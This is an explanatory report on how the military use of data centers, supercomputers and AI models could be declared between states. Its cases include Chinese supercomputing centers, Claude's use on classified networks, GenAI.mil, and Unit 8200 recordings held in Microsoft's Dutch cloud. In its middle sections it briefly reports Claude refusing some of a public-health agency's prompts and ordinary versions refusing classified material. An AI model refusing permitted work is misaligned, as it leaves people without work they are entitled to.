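Official descriptions of newer machines can be even vaguer. In June 2026, a Livermore strategist told Nextgov/FCW that Lynx, a new cluster, would handle "some classified workloads" and might also take on more data-intensive topics (*Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*, 2026). A declaration worded this way would be true for almost any military share of the cluster's use.

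France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, runs the EXA1 supercomputer for warhead simulation at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. It also operates an open computing center in the same town, where the Joliot-Curie machine has served French and European researchers. A declaration that gave only the operator and the town would not distinguish the weapons supercomputer from the open center.

### The Genesis Mission's shared machines

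In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up research with AI. The order calls for a common platform that links the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with secure cloud services. It lists national security among the program's purposes, alongside scientific discovery and energy.

A month earlier, the department had announced several large machines it would build with companies. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in two at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago: Solstice, with a planned 100,000 GPUs, and Equinox, with 10,000. AMD is supplying the chips for two more, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Argonne and Oak Ridge mainly do open science, and neither designs warheads.

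The partnership behind these projects reverses the usual arrangement in a commercial cloud. The government provides the site, companies contribute equipment and money, and both sides use the computing. The October announcements included a promise to share the computing but no figures for how much each side would get. That is a large omission for a machine the size of Solstice, where a tenth of the capacity would give the companies the equivalent of 10,000 GPUs on government land, and half would give them 50,000. The companies might use their share for consumer products, their own research or a defense customer. The government could use its share for cancer research or a national security project, so even a published split between public and private use would not show how much computing went to military work.

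The agreements with individual AI companies also do not show how the companies' models are used. OpenAI says that follow-on agreements to its memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department will govern future projects. A foreign government would need those later agreements, and probably the usage records too, to find out.

The division is clearer at Los Alamos, which is getting two machines, Mission and Vision, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia. Mission is for classified national security work and Vision is for open science, a split similar to Livermore's. Of the department's new projects, this pair would be the easiest to describe in a declaration, provided neither machine was later moved to a different network.

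### Why the United States listed Chinese centers

China's national supercomputing centers serve universities, companies and government agencies. Most public information about their military work comes from the United States, which has put seven of them on its Entity List. American firms need a license to export controlled goods to any organization on that list.

China's national supercomputing centers in Tianjin, Guangzhou and Changsha were the first three added to the US Entity List, in February 2015. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, also named the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that had used American processors and circuit boards to build the centers' TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers. The bureau said the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive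 activities".

The Bureau of Industry and Security added four more centers, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, in April 2021, and gave a broader reason than it had in 2015. According to its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the centers and three Chinese chip companies were involved in activities that support China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its programs for weapons of mass destruction. The bureau did not specify which center did which of these things. It also adopted a stricter licensing policy, presuming that applications would be denied instead of reviewing them case by case as it had promised in 2015.

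These listings are weak evidence of how much military work the centers do. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe", and a significant risk of future involvement can be enough. The notices give conclusions without the supporting intelligence, and the accusing government is China's main rival. The listings do show that American officials believed they had information about how the centers were used, beyond what could be inferred from their addresses and speeds. One of the aliases listed for the Shenzhen center is "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", which sounds like a business with many ordinary customers. The bureau did not estimate what fraction of any center's work was military, and the law did not require it to. The license requirement applies to the whole center, including its civilian users.

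### The alleged theft from the Tianjin center

In February 2026 an anonymous seller using the name FlamingChina posted samples online and offered what it said were 10 petabytes of files from the Tianjin center, about as much as 10,000 good laptops hold. The center serves more than 6,000 clients, according to Yee's April CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. The seller linked the files to the National University of Defense Technology, the military university that built the center's TianHe-1A. The seller also named the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which makes fighter jets, and the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, which makes airliners.

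Marc Hofer, a cybersecurity researcher who writes the blog NetAskari, examined the samples first. They came to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of the claimed total. His post *China's massive data leak of military secrets* describes screenshots of internal directories and user credentials, technical reports, radar data and pictures from physics simulations. One document, a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting munition, included computer models of bunkers, an aircraft carrier and HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that Taiwan has bought. Some of the radar data may have come from a weather radar.

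The munition report was marked *mimi* ("secret") for ten years. This is the lowest of China's three grades of state secret, although Yee's article refers to "highly classified defense documents".

Hofer and other specialists CNN consulted, including Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne, thought the samples were genuine. Cary said they were what one would expect from such a center. The specialists judged mainly by how plausible the files looked. CNN could not verify where the files came from, and nobody outside the sale appears to have examined the full collection.

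The size of the theft is the most doubtful part. Hofer later exchanged messages with someone who claimed to be the hacker and said the copying had taken about six months. Moving 10 petabytes in that time would require an average of about 5 gigabits per second. That is possible for a center with thousands of remote users, but someone should have noticed. The supposed hacker said nobody did because a network of many computers had taken the data piece by piece. NetAskari, in *NSCC hack*, reports seeing screenshots of a storage system holding roughly the claimed amount, though Hofer cautioned that this was not proof. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) collected further doubts, including a malware archivist's estimate that storing so much data would cost at least $43,000 a month. Chinese authorities had not commented when that article appeared.

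If the samples are genuine, they are good evidence that weapons researchers used the Tianjin center in 2025, alongside many civilian clients. They reveal little about the military share of its use, because a seller hoping for hundreds of thousands of dollars would naturally advertise with the most alarming files. The number of clients doesn't reveal much either, since one defense contractor may use more computing than a thousand small firms. The samples that Hofer and CNN described concern conventional weapons, so they neither confirm nor refute the American claim about nuclear explosives.

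### What allocation records add

Outsiders would have had less need of stolen files if the Tianjin center had published a list of its users and their hours. Several American centers publish such lists for their open machines. The fact sheets in the DOE Office of Science's *2025 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Award* (2025) give each project's title, its researchers and their employers, and the computing centers it will use. *2019 Allocation Awards* (2019), from NERSC, the Energy Department's center in Berkeley, California, also gives each project's sponsor and hours. Listing the hours lets readers see that one storage project received about 9 million hours and another project only 1,000, a difference that a list of users alone would hide.

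Livermore's open-research competition covers Tuolumne and three other unclassified machines, which together have 5,000 nodes. Running continuously for a year, they could supply 43.8 million node hours. The competition awarded 5 million in 2025, or about 11 percent of that capacity. The remainder includes time for ASC, paying users and maintenance, but the award list does not break it down.

Project titles and researchers' employers help identify the work, but they can mislead. The DOE Office of Science's *2024 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Award* (2024) includes a project led by Fikret Aydin of Livermore on RAS and RAF, proteins whose faults can cause cancer. Counting hours by employer would credit that work to a nuclear weapons laboratory. But Livermore's list of open-science projects for 2025 includes countermeasures against biological and chemical weapons. Two governments could reasonably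 disagree about whether this defensive work is military.

Time on classified machines is also allocated. LeGendre and Bertsch mention a new process for giving regular customers time on El Capitan, so the government presumably has a record of who receives it, even if foreigners will never see the project names. The total time given to each broad category of work would be much less sensitive than the full list, though it would still reveal something about the weapons program's priorities.

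All these lists show hours awarded, and projects often use fewer. The scheduler's log of completed jobs is a better basis for estimating the military share, since it records which account ran each job, on how many nodes and for how long. At a center like Tianjin, such a log could show whether the military university used 1 percent or 60 percent of the machine's computing time last year.

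## How trained models and computing capacity pass from civilian to military use

The main product of an AI data center is the trained model, which can be used elsewhere. Armed forces can therefore use a model from a site that has never had a military tenant. The site's scheduler logs would not show this use, because they only record what each machine there did. Armed forces can also buy or commandeer time on machines that used to serve civilians.

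### From a commercial training run to a classified network

The best-documented case is Claude, a general-purpose language model made by the American company Anthropic. In March 2026 Anthropic sued the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and the litigation revealed many details of Claude's military use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that neither side disputed.

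Claude started as a commercial product. US intelligence and defense agencies began using it in 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a group of versions for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), ordinary versions may refuse to work with classified material, and the company trained Claude Gov to handle it better. Anthropic could have done that training on the same rented machines as its commercial work. A declaration of the training sites might list Anthropic as a tenant, or only the cloud provider that rents out the machines, and either entry would be accurate. Training a model for government use therefore need not add a government name to a site's list of tenants.

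The next step is to copy the weights to the military's network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take about 13 minutes to send over an ordinary 10-gigabit link. A classified region has no such link to the outside, so staff have to bring the files in on approved media or through a one-way connection. A declaration of location, owner and capacity would not reveal either kind of transfer.

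Cloud providers and the Defense Department test the security and behavior of every new Claude model before approving it for operations. They repeat the tests each time because developers have to replace a trained model whole and cannot patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic hands over the files and answers questions but doesn't run the tests.

A military customer can also adapt a model to its own material. In retrieval, the lighter method, software searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the user's question, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on the customer's data. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, described fine-tuning Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The American company Meta had published Llama for anyone to download,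 but its license prohibited military use.

The computing needed to train a model rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so fine-tuning on a small amount of text needs little. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens (word fragments), using 50,000 accelerators for 90 days, or 108 million accelerator-hours. An intelligence agency then fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its reports. With one 20,000th as much text, the job takes about 5,400 accelerator-hours, which 512 accelerators could finish overnight. It is not clear from public records how much the Defense Department fine-tunes commercial models.

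Finally, the military runs the model. Running it on the same 512 accelerators around the clock for a year would take about 4.5 million accelerator-hours, or 4 percent of the 108 million used in the original training. A declaration that covered the classified region might include the 512 chips but would not name the model on them. The two governments would have to decide whether any of the training hours counted toward the military share. If they counted only the hours that military users consumed, nearly all the computing behind a military model would be recorded as civilian.

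Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot open, alter or shut down the military's copy, or see the prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Its own records would therefore do little to help an official compile a declaration. The situation is different when an AI company hosts the model itself. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude when the model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

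### GenAI.mil and the classified-network agreements

Military users sometimes use models in the commercial cloud, so no one has to move the weights to a separate network. The War Department (2025) opened GenAI.mil, its AI service for unclassified work, on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Google Cloud (2025) described the product as a combination of its models and its commercial cloud, authorized at impact level 5, and said it would be available to 3 million civilian and military staff. Google runs its level 5 service from its public data centers, so a declaration of those sites would have been the same before and after the launch.

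More than 1.3 million people used the service in its first five months, and by September 2026 it had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the staff Google had expected to reach.

Even so, the computing involved may be small. The department counted "tens of millions" of prompts in those first five months. Fifty million would be about 330,000 a day, while ChatGPT handled roughly 2.5 billion a day in mid-2025. The comparison is rough because an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, can use far more computing than a chat. The department also counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a US official who said the platform did not let the official build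 agents.

The War Department went to several suppliers at once for classified work. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns the AI company xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) dates the announcement to May 1, 2026, in a letter questioning the department about the deals. The companies are to provide resources for "lawful operational use" on networks at impact levels 6 and 7. Level 7 is not on the Defense Information Systems Agency's published scale, but Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

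The list includes companies that make models, companies that rent out machines, and some that do both. The announcement gave no sites, chip counts or division of work among the eight. A foreign government could learn from it which companies' models might soon be on American classified networks, but not how much computing they would use. A list of data centers would not reveal which companies' models those were.

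### Anthropic's refusal and the war with Iran

Anthropic was missing from the May list because of a dispute over terms. The company said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, from February 27, 2026, that it had been the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks and had supported the military since June 2024. It accepted all lawful national security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow "any lawful use".

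On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

American forces kept using Claude as they attacked Iran. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran*, quoted a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* also relied on unnamed sources to report that Claude was used in the war. Pentagon officials described more routine tasks, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's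 Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*: summarizing long reports, organizing logistics data and finding gaps in supplies.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as the military applications the company had supported. This is the best on-the-record account, and it makes the broader reports plausible. But Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, so Amodei was presumably relying on what customers had told the company. The claim about identifying targets rests mainly on the Journal's reporting. There appears to be no public record of which data centers ran Claude for any of these tasks.

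Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. A refusal like this mostly affects the next model, because the military already has its copy of the current one. Amodei offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost during the transition so that troops would not lose them in the middle of a war.

The courts later disagreed about the penalties. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and neither case was about that question.

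An official ban also does not reliably show which models the military uses. The district court noted news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Sending the jobs to commercial machines

Computing capacity passes to military use most simply through a purchase. An agency with an approved cloud account orders more machines, and the provider's software assigns some that another customer has released. Published contract values reveal little about this use. For example, the ceiling on Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the U.S. Department of Defense, $200 million over two years, does not show where the work would run or for how many hours. A provider might even run some work in another country.

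Military supercomputing centers are also gaining access to commercial clouds. The High Performance Computing Modernization Program runs the Defense Department's supercomputing centers for scientists and engineers. *Hybrid High Performance Computing*, a catalog entry from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, explains that the centers own a fixed set of machines, so they cannot easily expand when demand rises, and they get new hardware late.

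In June 2026 the software company Parallel Works announced a contract to give the program's users one interface for the supercomputing centers and the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. An engineer whose job would otherwise wait in a center's queue can run it on rented machines. The system is approved for work up to impact level 5, and the company expects thousands of users. It says setting up a workload now takes hours instead of days.

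Suppose a center with 1,000 busy nodes sends a week of military aircraft simulations to a commercial site. The country's military computing would rise for that week, but a declaration would still list the center at 1,000 nodes, and the commercial site's capacity would not change. The entire increase would occur at a site that might be listed as civilian.

Parallel Works did not publish how much work it expects to send to the clouds, and its claims about speed come from a press release. The first major user was the Naval Research Laboratory, for weather forecasting, which raises little concern. The amount of work that can move to the clouds also depends on spare capacity, and AI companies reserve many of the largest groups of accelerators for long periods. The Defense Innovation Unit notes that the software assigns and tracks workloads across both kinds of site, so the government may have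 a single record of this program's military jobs on several companies' machines. That record could be useful for a declaration.

### Laws that give defense work priority

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept defense contracts and perform them ahead of its other work, even in peacetime and without declaring an emergency. The act also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and it shields a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break other contracts. The Defense Department regularly uses the priority power for weapons and parts. An order to a cloud provider could delay a film studio's jobs and give the accelerators to the Air Force, so the military would not have to wait for spare capacity. There appears to be no public example of such an order for AI computing.

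At a meeting with Anthropic on February 24, 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. This might not have worked, because federal rules allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or the order is for a service the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that an unrestricted Claude was a different product. Hegseth chose to exclude the company instead, so no court had to decide whether the act could be used this way.

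China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, lets the state requisition civilian resources, including companies' production and service facilities, after a formal decision to mobilize. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on full or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act first and then report to the committee. Owners must comply with requisitions, and the state must return the property after use and compensate them for losses. The law also provides for peacetime surveys of what the state could mobilize, so officials may already have a list of useful data centers.

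An American priority order changes which customers a company serves first, while a Chinese requisition can take over the facility itself. The American power is easier to use quietly, because a Chinese mobilization order would probably be public, and would alarm other governments far more than any change in a data center's tenants. This comparison of legal texts is limited, though, because the Chinese government needs special powers less in peacetime, when it already controls the national supercomputing centers and has great influence over private cloud companies.

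A basic declaration would not show that either law had been used. Even after a Chinese requisition, the owner's name would stay the same, because the state takes over the use of the property without taking title.

### How fast a switch can happen

The speed of a switch depends on how much approval the work needs. These are the times on record from the American cases:

| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
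| Set up a military workload in a commercial cloud through an approved system | Hours, according to Parallel Works |
| Test ChatGPT for unclassified military use | Months |
| Replace Claude on classified networks | About 90 percent done in six and a half months |
| Vet Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance | 18 months |

Security testing can delay a model's military deployment. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in early July 2026, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026). It arrived on August 31 after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Pentagon's Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that xAI's Grok joined at the same time.

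Replacing a model that is already part of other software takes longer. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only model authorized for classified settings until early 2026. The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days from March 5, or until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off those products. The work on Maven, a Palantir system that helps commanders analyze intelligence and choose targets, had moved months earlier. Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of September.

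As with Venado's move, almost the entire change of supplier would have fallen between one January declaration and the next. If the declarations named models at all, the one in January 2026 would have shown the military relying on Claude for classified work, and the next would have listed several of Claude's competitors. In between, a foreign government would have had to rely on press reports. The American press covered this switch closely because the two sides were fighting in public, and it might not have reported a quiet one at all.

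Even a declaration that reported use over the whole year could hide shorter changes. Suppose a site that normally serves only civilian customers gives all its machines to the military for 36 days. Its military share for the year would be about 10 percent, the same as if the military had used a tenth of the machines every day. On a site with 50,000 accelerators, 36 days would allow more than 40 million accelerator-hours of concentrated work, which could include training a substantial military model.

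A fast switch is hardest at the classified levels, where an operator would first need a secure room, a link to the Secret network and cleared staff. Venado made the switch within a few months, but it was at a weapons laboratory that already had all three. An ordinary commercial site would probably take longer, and some of the preparation might be visible in building permits.

Much military work doesn't face these obstacles, because logistics, weather forecasting and a good deal of planning can run at level 5 or below. Companies also mostly need to go through the approvals only once. Anthropic spent 18 months obtaining its clearance, but a company that already has one can take on a new classified contract much faster. The military also sets the rules itself, and in wartime its officials can accept more risk and let a system run before it meets every requirement.

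A company's refusal has less effect than it did in February 2026, when Anthropic's position mattered because the department had no other model ready for classified work. Nine weeks later, the department had agreements with eight companies, and Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. One company's refusal can now slow a particular project, but several companies would probably have to refuse together to keep leading models out of military use. Even then, the military could still use models that anyone can download.

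### Models that leave fixed sites

Training needs a large fixed site, but inference can run in a vehicle. A server with eight recent accelerators has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough for the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. It draws around 15 kilowatts, which a generator on a small trailer can supply. With the weights on board, the model keeps working when the enemy jams or cuts the link to the nearest data center.

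Amazon has offered the Defense Department a data center in a shipping container since 2023. In June 2026 it entered a venture with Anduril, an American company that makes drones and battlefield software. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril and Amazon's mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*, reported that the venture's mobile data centers would bring computing to the front lines and that Amazon had named Anduril its preferred national security provider.

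A declaration organized by site is poorly suited to such units. A container might be in Texas in January and on a ship in March, and each one would be too small to meet any likely threshold for declaration. Together they could still matter, since a hundred containers with 64 accelerators each would hold 6,400, two and a half times as many as Venado.

Mobile units need fuel and cooling, and even a container with 64 accelerators is far too small to train a leading model. An enemy that captured one might recover the model weights, so a company or the military may send smaller, less valuable models to the front and keep the best ones at guarded sites.

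## Military work in data centers abroad

Armed forces also store data and run software at fixed sites outside their own countries. A state that declared only the data centers on its own territory would omit this work. The host country's list would include the buildings, but a reader would assume the computing inside was the host's own. Both lists could be accurate without identifying the foreign military user.

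### Unit 8200's recordings in the Netherlands

The best-documented case involves Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, which is similar in role to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, traces the case to a meeting at Microsoft's headquarters in late 2021. Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, wanted a separate area in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which sources said was for storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but Sariel wanted to keep the calls of millions. Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

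According to leaked Microsoft documents, the company's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Servers in Ireland and Israel held smaller amounts. It is unclear how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. Three intelligence sources said the unit's recordings had helped officers plan airstrikes in Gaza. If so, this work would count as military under almost any definition, and much of the data behind it was stored in the Netherlands, which was not fighting the war.

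A store of this size would fit on 575 disks of 20 terabytes each, or 1,725 if the provider kept three copies, and a few racks can hold that many. A declaration of the Dutch sites' capacity in megawatts or accelerators would have been almost the same with or without the Israeli data. The military share would also have been a poor measure of the data, because it measures computing, and most of the recordings were probably sitting on disks at any given moment.

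The reporters learned about the storage by interviewing 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and from a cache of Microsoft's internal files that the Guardian obtained. A foreign government could have found out in the same way, or through its own spies, but not by studying the buildings.

### What Microsoft could see and what it cut off

In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. The company confirmed that it sold software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to the Israeli defense ministry. It said it could not see how customers use its software on their own machines or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

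Neither limit applied to data in Microsoft's own Dutch data centers. Microsoft later said it had not known what the data was. +972 Magazine reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit daily, and one intelligence source thought that staff at the Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed the contents. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians. Both accounts are consistent with Microsoft knowing that the unit was storing a large amount of data and not asking why.

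The Guardian published its story on August 6, 2025, and on August 15 Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, then told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith's message is undated, and accounts of the case mention both August and September. *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, dates the revelation to August and Microsoft's announcement of the cut-off to September 25.

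The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. Once somebody had made a specific allegation, the business records were enough to confirm the storage in the Netherlands within six weeks. They were less useful for establishing what the data was for. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

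Microsoft disabled only certain subscriptions belonging to one unit of the ministry, including some storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith did not name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200.

The unit had apparently moved the recordings by then. The Israeli news site Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relayed a later Guardian report that a Dutch data center had held up to 8,000 terabytes of them before the unit hastily moved them. The earlier figure of 11,500 terabytes may be consistent with this, since it covered all Israeli military data in the Netherlands. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* gives Amazon's cloud as the reported destination, and neither Amazon nor the army responded to requests for comment. Spread over the 50 days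 between the Guardian's first story and the cut-off, the transfer would have needed an average of about 15 gigabits per second, well within the capacity of a large data center's links.

### The American rule on data location

The United States keeps most of its defense data out of foreign commercial data centers. Its purchasing rules require cloud providers to hold the data within the 50 states, the District of Columbia or outlying areas such as Guam. The exceptions are data on the Defense Department's own premises and data that an official has authorized a provider to keep elsewhere. The Pentagon's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, which took effect in February 2026 as part of an effort to remove unnecessary rules, kept this requirement.

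The text does not limit the exception for the department's premises to those in the United States, so a server on a US base in Germany or Japan would comply. A list of sites in the United States would not include that server.

For other foreign locations, the decision belongs to the "authorizing official", the senior official who accepts responsibility for a system's risks. The department's guidance for its buyers, DFARS PGI's *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, says the contracting officer must have that official's written authorization before notifying the provider in writing. Neither the authorization nor the notice has to be published, so a foreign government can learn the normal practice from the rule but not how many exceptions exist.

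The rule also covers only government data, meaning information that the government creates or obtains in its official business. It does not apply when a company trains its own model on its own data in Norway or Abu Dhabi, even if the Pentagon later buys the model.

Pentagon contract rules also limit what an American operator could declare. DFARS's *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), the standard clause in Pentagon cloud contracts, bars a provider from disclosing government data unless the contract specifically authorizes it. If storing or processing that data generates further data, the provider may use it only to manage the service, unless the Pentagon approves another use in writing. The clause exempts the provider's business records, such as financial records, which probably include a monthly bill but might not include a detailed log of defense jobs. Secrecy laws or other contract terms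 could still prevent the company from publishing the bill.

The clause also requires the provider to tell the Pentagon promptly when any third party requests access to this protected data, including by warrant or subpoena, and to help guard against unauthorized disclosure. An American cloud company would therefore have to notify the Pentagon if a host government demanded such data.

### Ukraine's battlefield software and NATO's approval of Amazon

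Ukraine has moved military computing abroad. Its Delta system gives troops and commanders a shared map of the battlefield, using reports from soldiers, drones, satellites and cameras. On February 4, 2023, the cabinet allowed the military to put Delta in a cloud outside the country to protect it from Russian missiles and cyberattacks, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces*.

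*Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Delta stores and processes all its data on servers in foreign countries. Nearly the whole Ukrainian military uses Delta. Soldiers enter more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, and drone operators use it to plan about 106,000 missions. Delta also includes Avengers, an AI program that searches video for enemy equipment. Ukraine's defense ministry reported that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces a week. If Avengers runs on the same foreign servers, as the description of Delta implies, a list of data centers in Ukraine would omit those running some of the most important military AI in the war.

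Ukraine has not moved all its systems abroad. An official quoted in Odessa Journal said that a later law would let the armed forces host their systems in the clouds of NATO countries, but that the register of conscripts would stay in Ukraine. A declaration would have to combine sites in several countries to give a fair picture.

The amount of data stored abroad is a poor indicator of what it is used for. By mid-2022, Ukrainian ministries, universities, companies and individuals had moved more than 10 petabytes to the cloud, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). That is close to the 11.5 petabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, but much of the Ukrainian data was unrelated to fighting.

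Estonia went further in protecting its data from the host country. It keeps copies of important state records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025), a study that Amazon supported, presents this as protection against occupation or disruption. Luxembourg has agreed by treaty to treat the premises as inviolable, much like an embassy. Luxembourg's officials could declare the address, but they would need Estonia's permission to go in and see what the machines were doing.

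NATO has made it easier for its members to use one another's data centers. In September 2026, Amazon became the first cloud company approved to handle "NATO Restricted" information, the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels, for every member state. Spain's National Cryptologic Center assessed Amazon's services, and NATO accepted the findings for all its members (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*). According to Kelly (2026), in *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*, 15 Amazon regions are eligible, seven of them in mainland Europe.

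Italy could therefore put a military logistics system in Amazon's Spanish region, or in Ohio. A Spanish list would include an American company's data centers in Aragón, but readers could not tell from it whether the military users there were Spanish, Italian or from any of the other 30 NATO members. NATO's decision, like the Pentagon's cloud approvals, only permits such use. Each government must still accredit its own systems, and the approval is not evidence that any system has moved.

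Ireland is not a NATO member, so Amazon's region there falls outside the approval. Yet Microsoft's data centers in Ireland held Israeli military data. Alliances and formal approvals can help researchers find foreign military work, but a military can use data centers almost anywhere through an ordinary commercial contract.

### Who should declare the work

Three parties could declare military work in a foreign data center: the host state, the state that uses it, and the company that operates it.

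| | Host state | Using state | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | The address, owner and power supply, but usually not the tenants | The purpose and the military unit, but not always the building | The accounts, location, storage and machine-hours, but often not the purpose |
| What it may lawfully disclose | Its own planning and energy records, within its confidentiality laws | Whatever it chooses to declassify, unless it has promised the host or operator secrecy | Its own business records, unless a contract or secrecy law forbids it |
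| What it has reason to hide | Its part in another country's war, and anything that might drive away investors | The scale and purpose of the work, and its dependence on a foreign site | Controversial customers, and weaknesses that might worry other customers |

In the Unit 8200 case, the Dutch government could have declared Microsoft's data centers accurately without mentioning Israel. There is no public sign that it knew about the recordings before the Guardian's story. In Ireland, too, the press raised the matter, as in The Journal's *Questions for Ireland as investigation reveals Microsoft data centre use*.

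A host country can use its laws to learn more about foreign military work in its data centers, but doing so gives the foreign user a reason to leave or conceal the work. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice and finance ministries warned from the start that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over Israeli data. A 2022 legal opinion cited French and German laws on human rights in supply chains, and the justice ministry noted that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Unit 8200 stored data in the Netherlands anyway, and the data was moved out after the press reported it.

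Israel had the most information and the authority to release it, but was the least willing to do so. After the story appeared, the army said in a statement to +972 Magazine that it had never worked with Microsoft on storing or processing data. Seven weeks later, Microsoft reported evidence that the defense ministry had been using its storage in the Netherlands. The army might defend its wording by saying that the contracts were with the ministry, or that Microsoft merely rented out the disks. Even so, a foreign government that accepted the statement as a declaration would have reached the wrong conclusion.

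Microsoft could have declared the amount of storage and the country without reading any files, provided its contract with the ministry allowed it. But it had little commercial reason to do so, since it estimated in internal documents from 2023 that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Microsoft also could no longer see the data once the unit moved it, so a declaration by Microsoft alone would have shown Israeli use falling even if the same recordings were by then on Amazon's machines.

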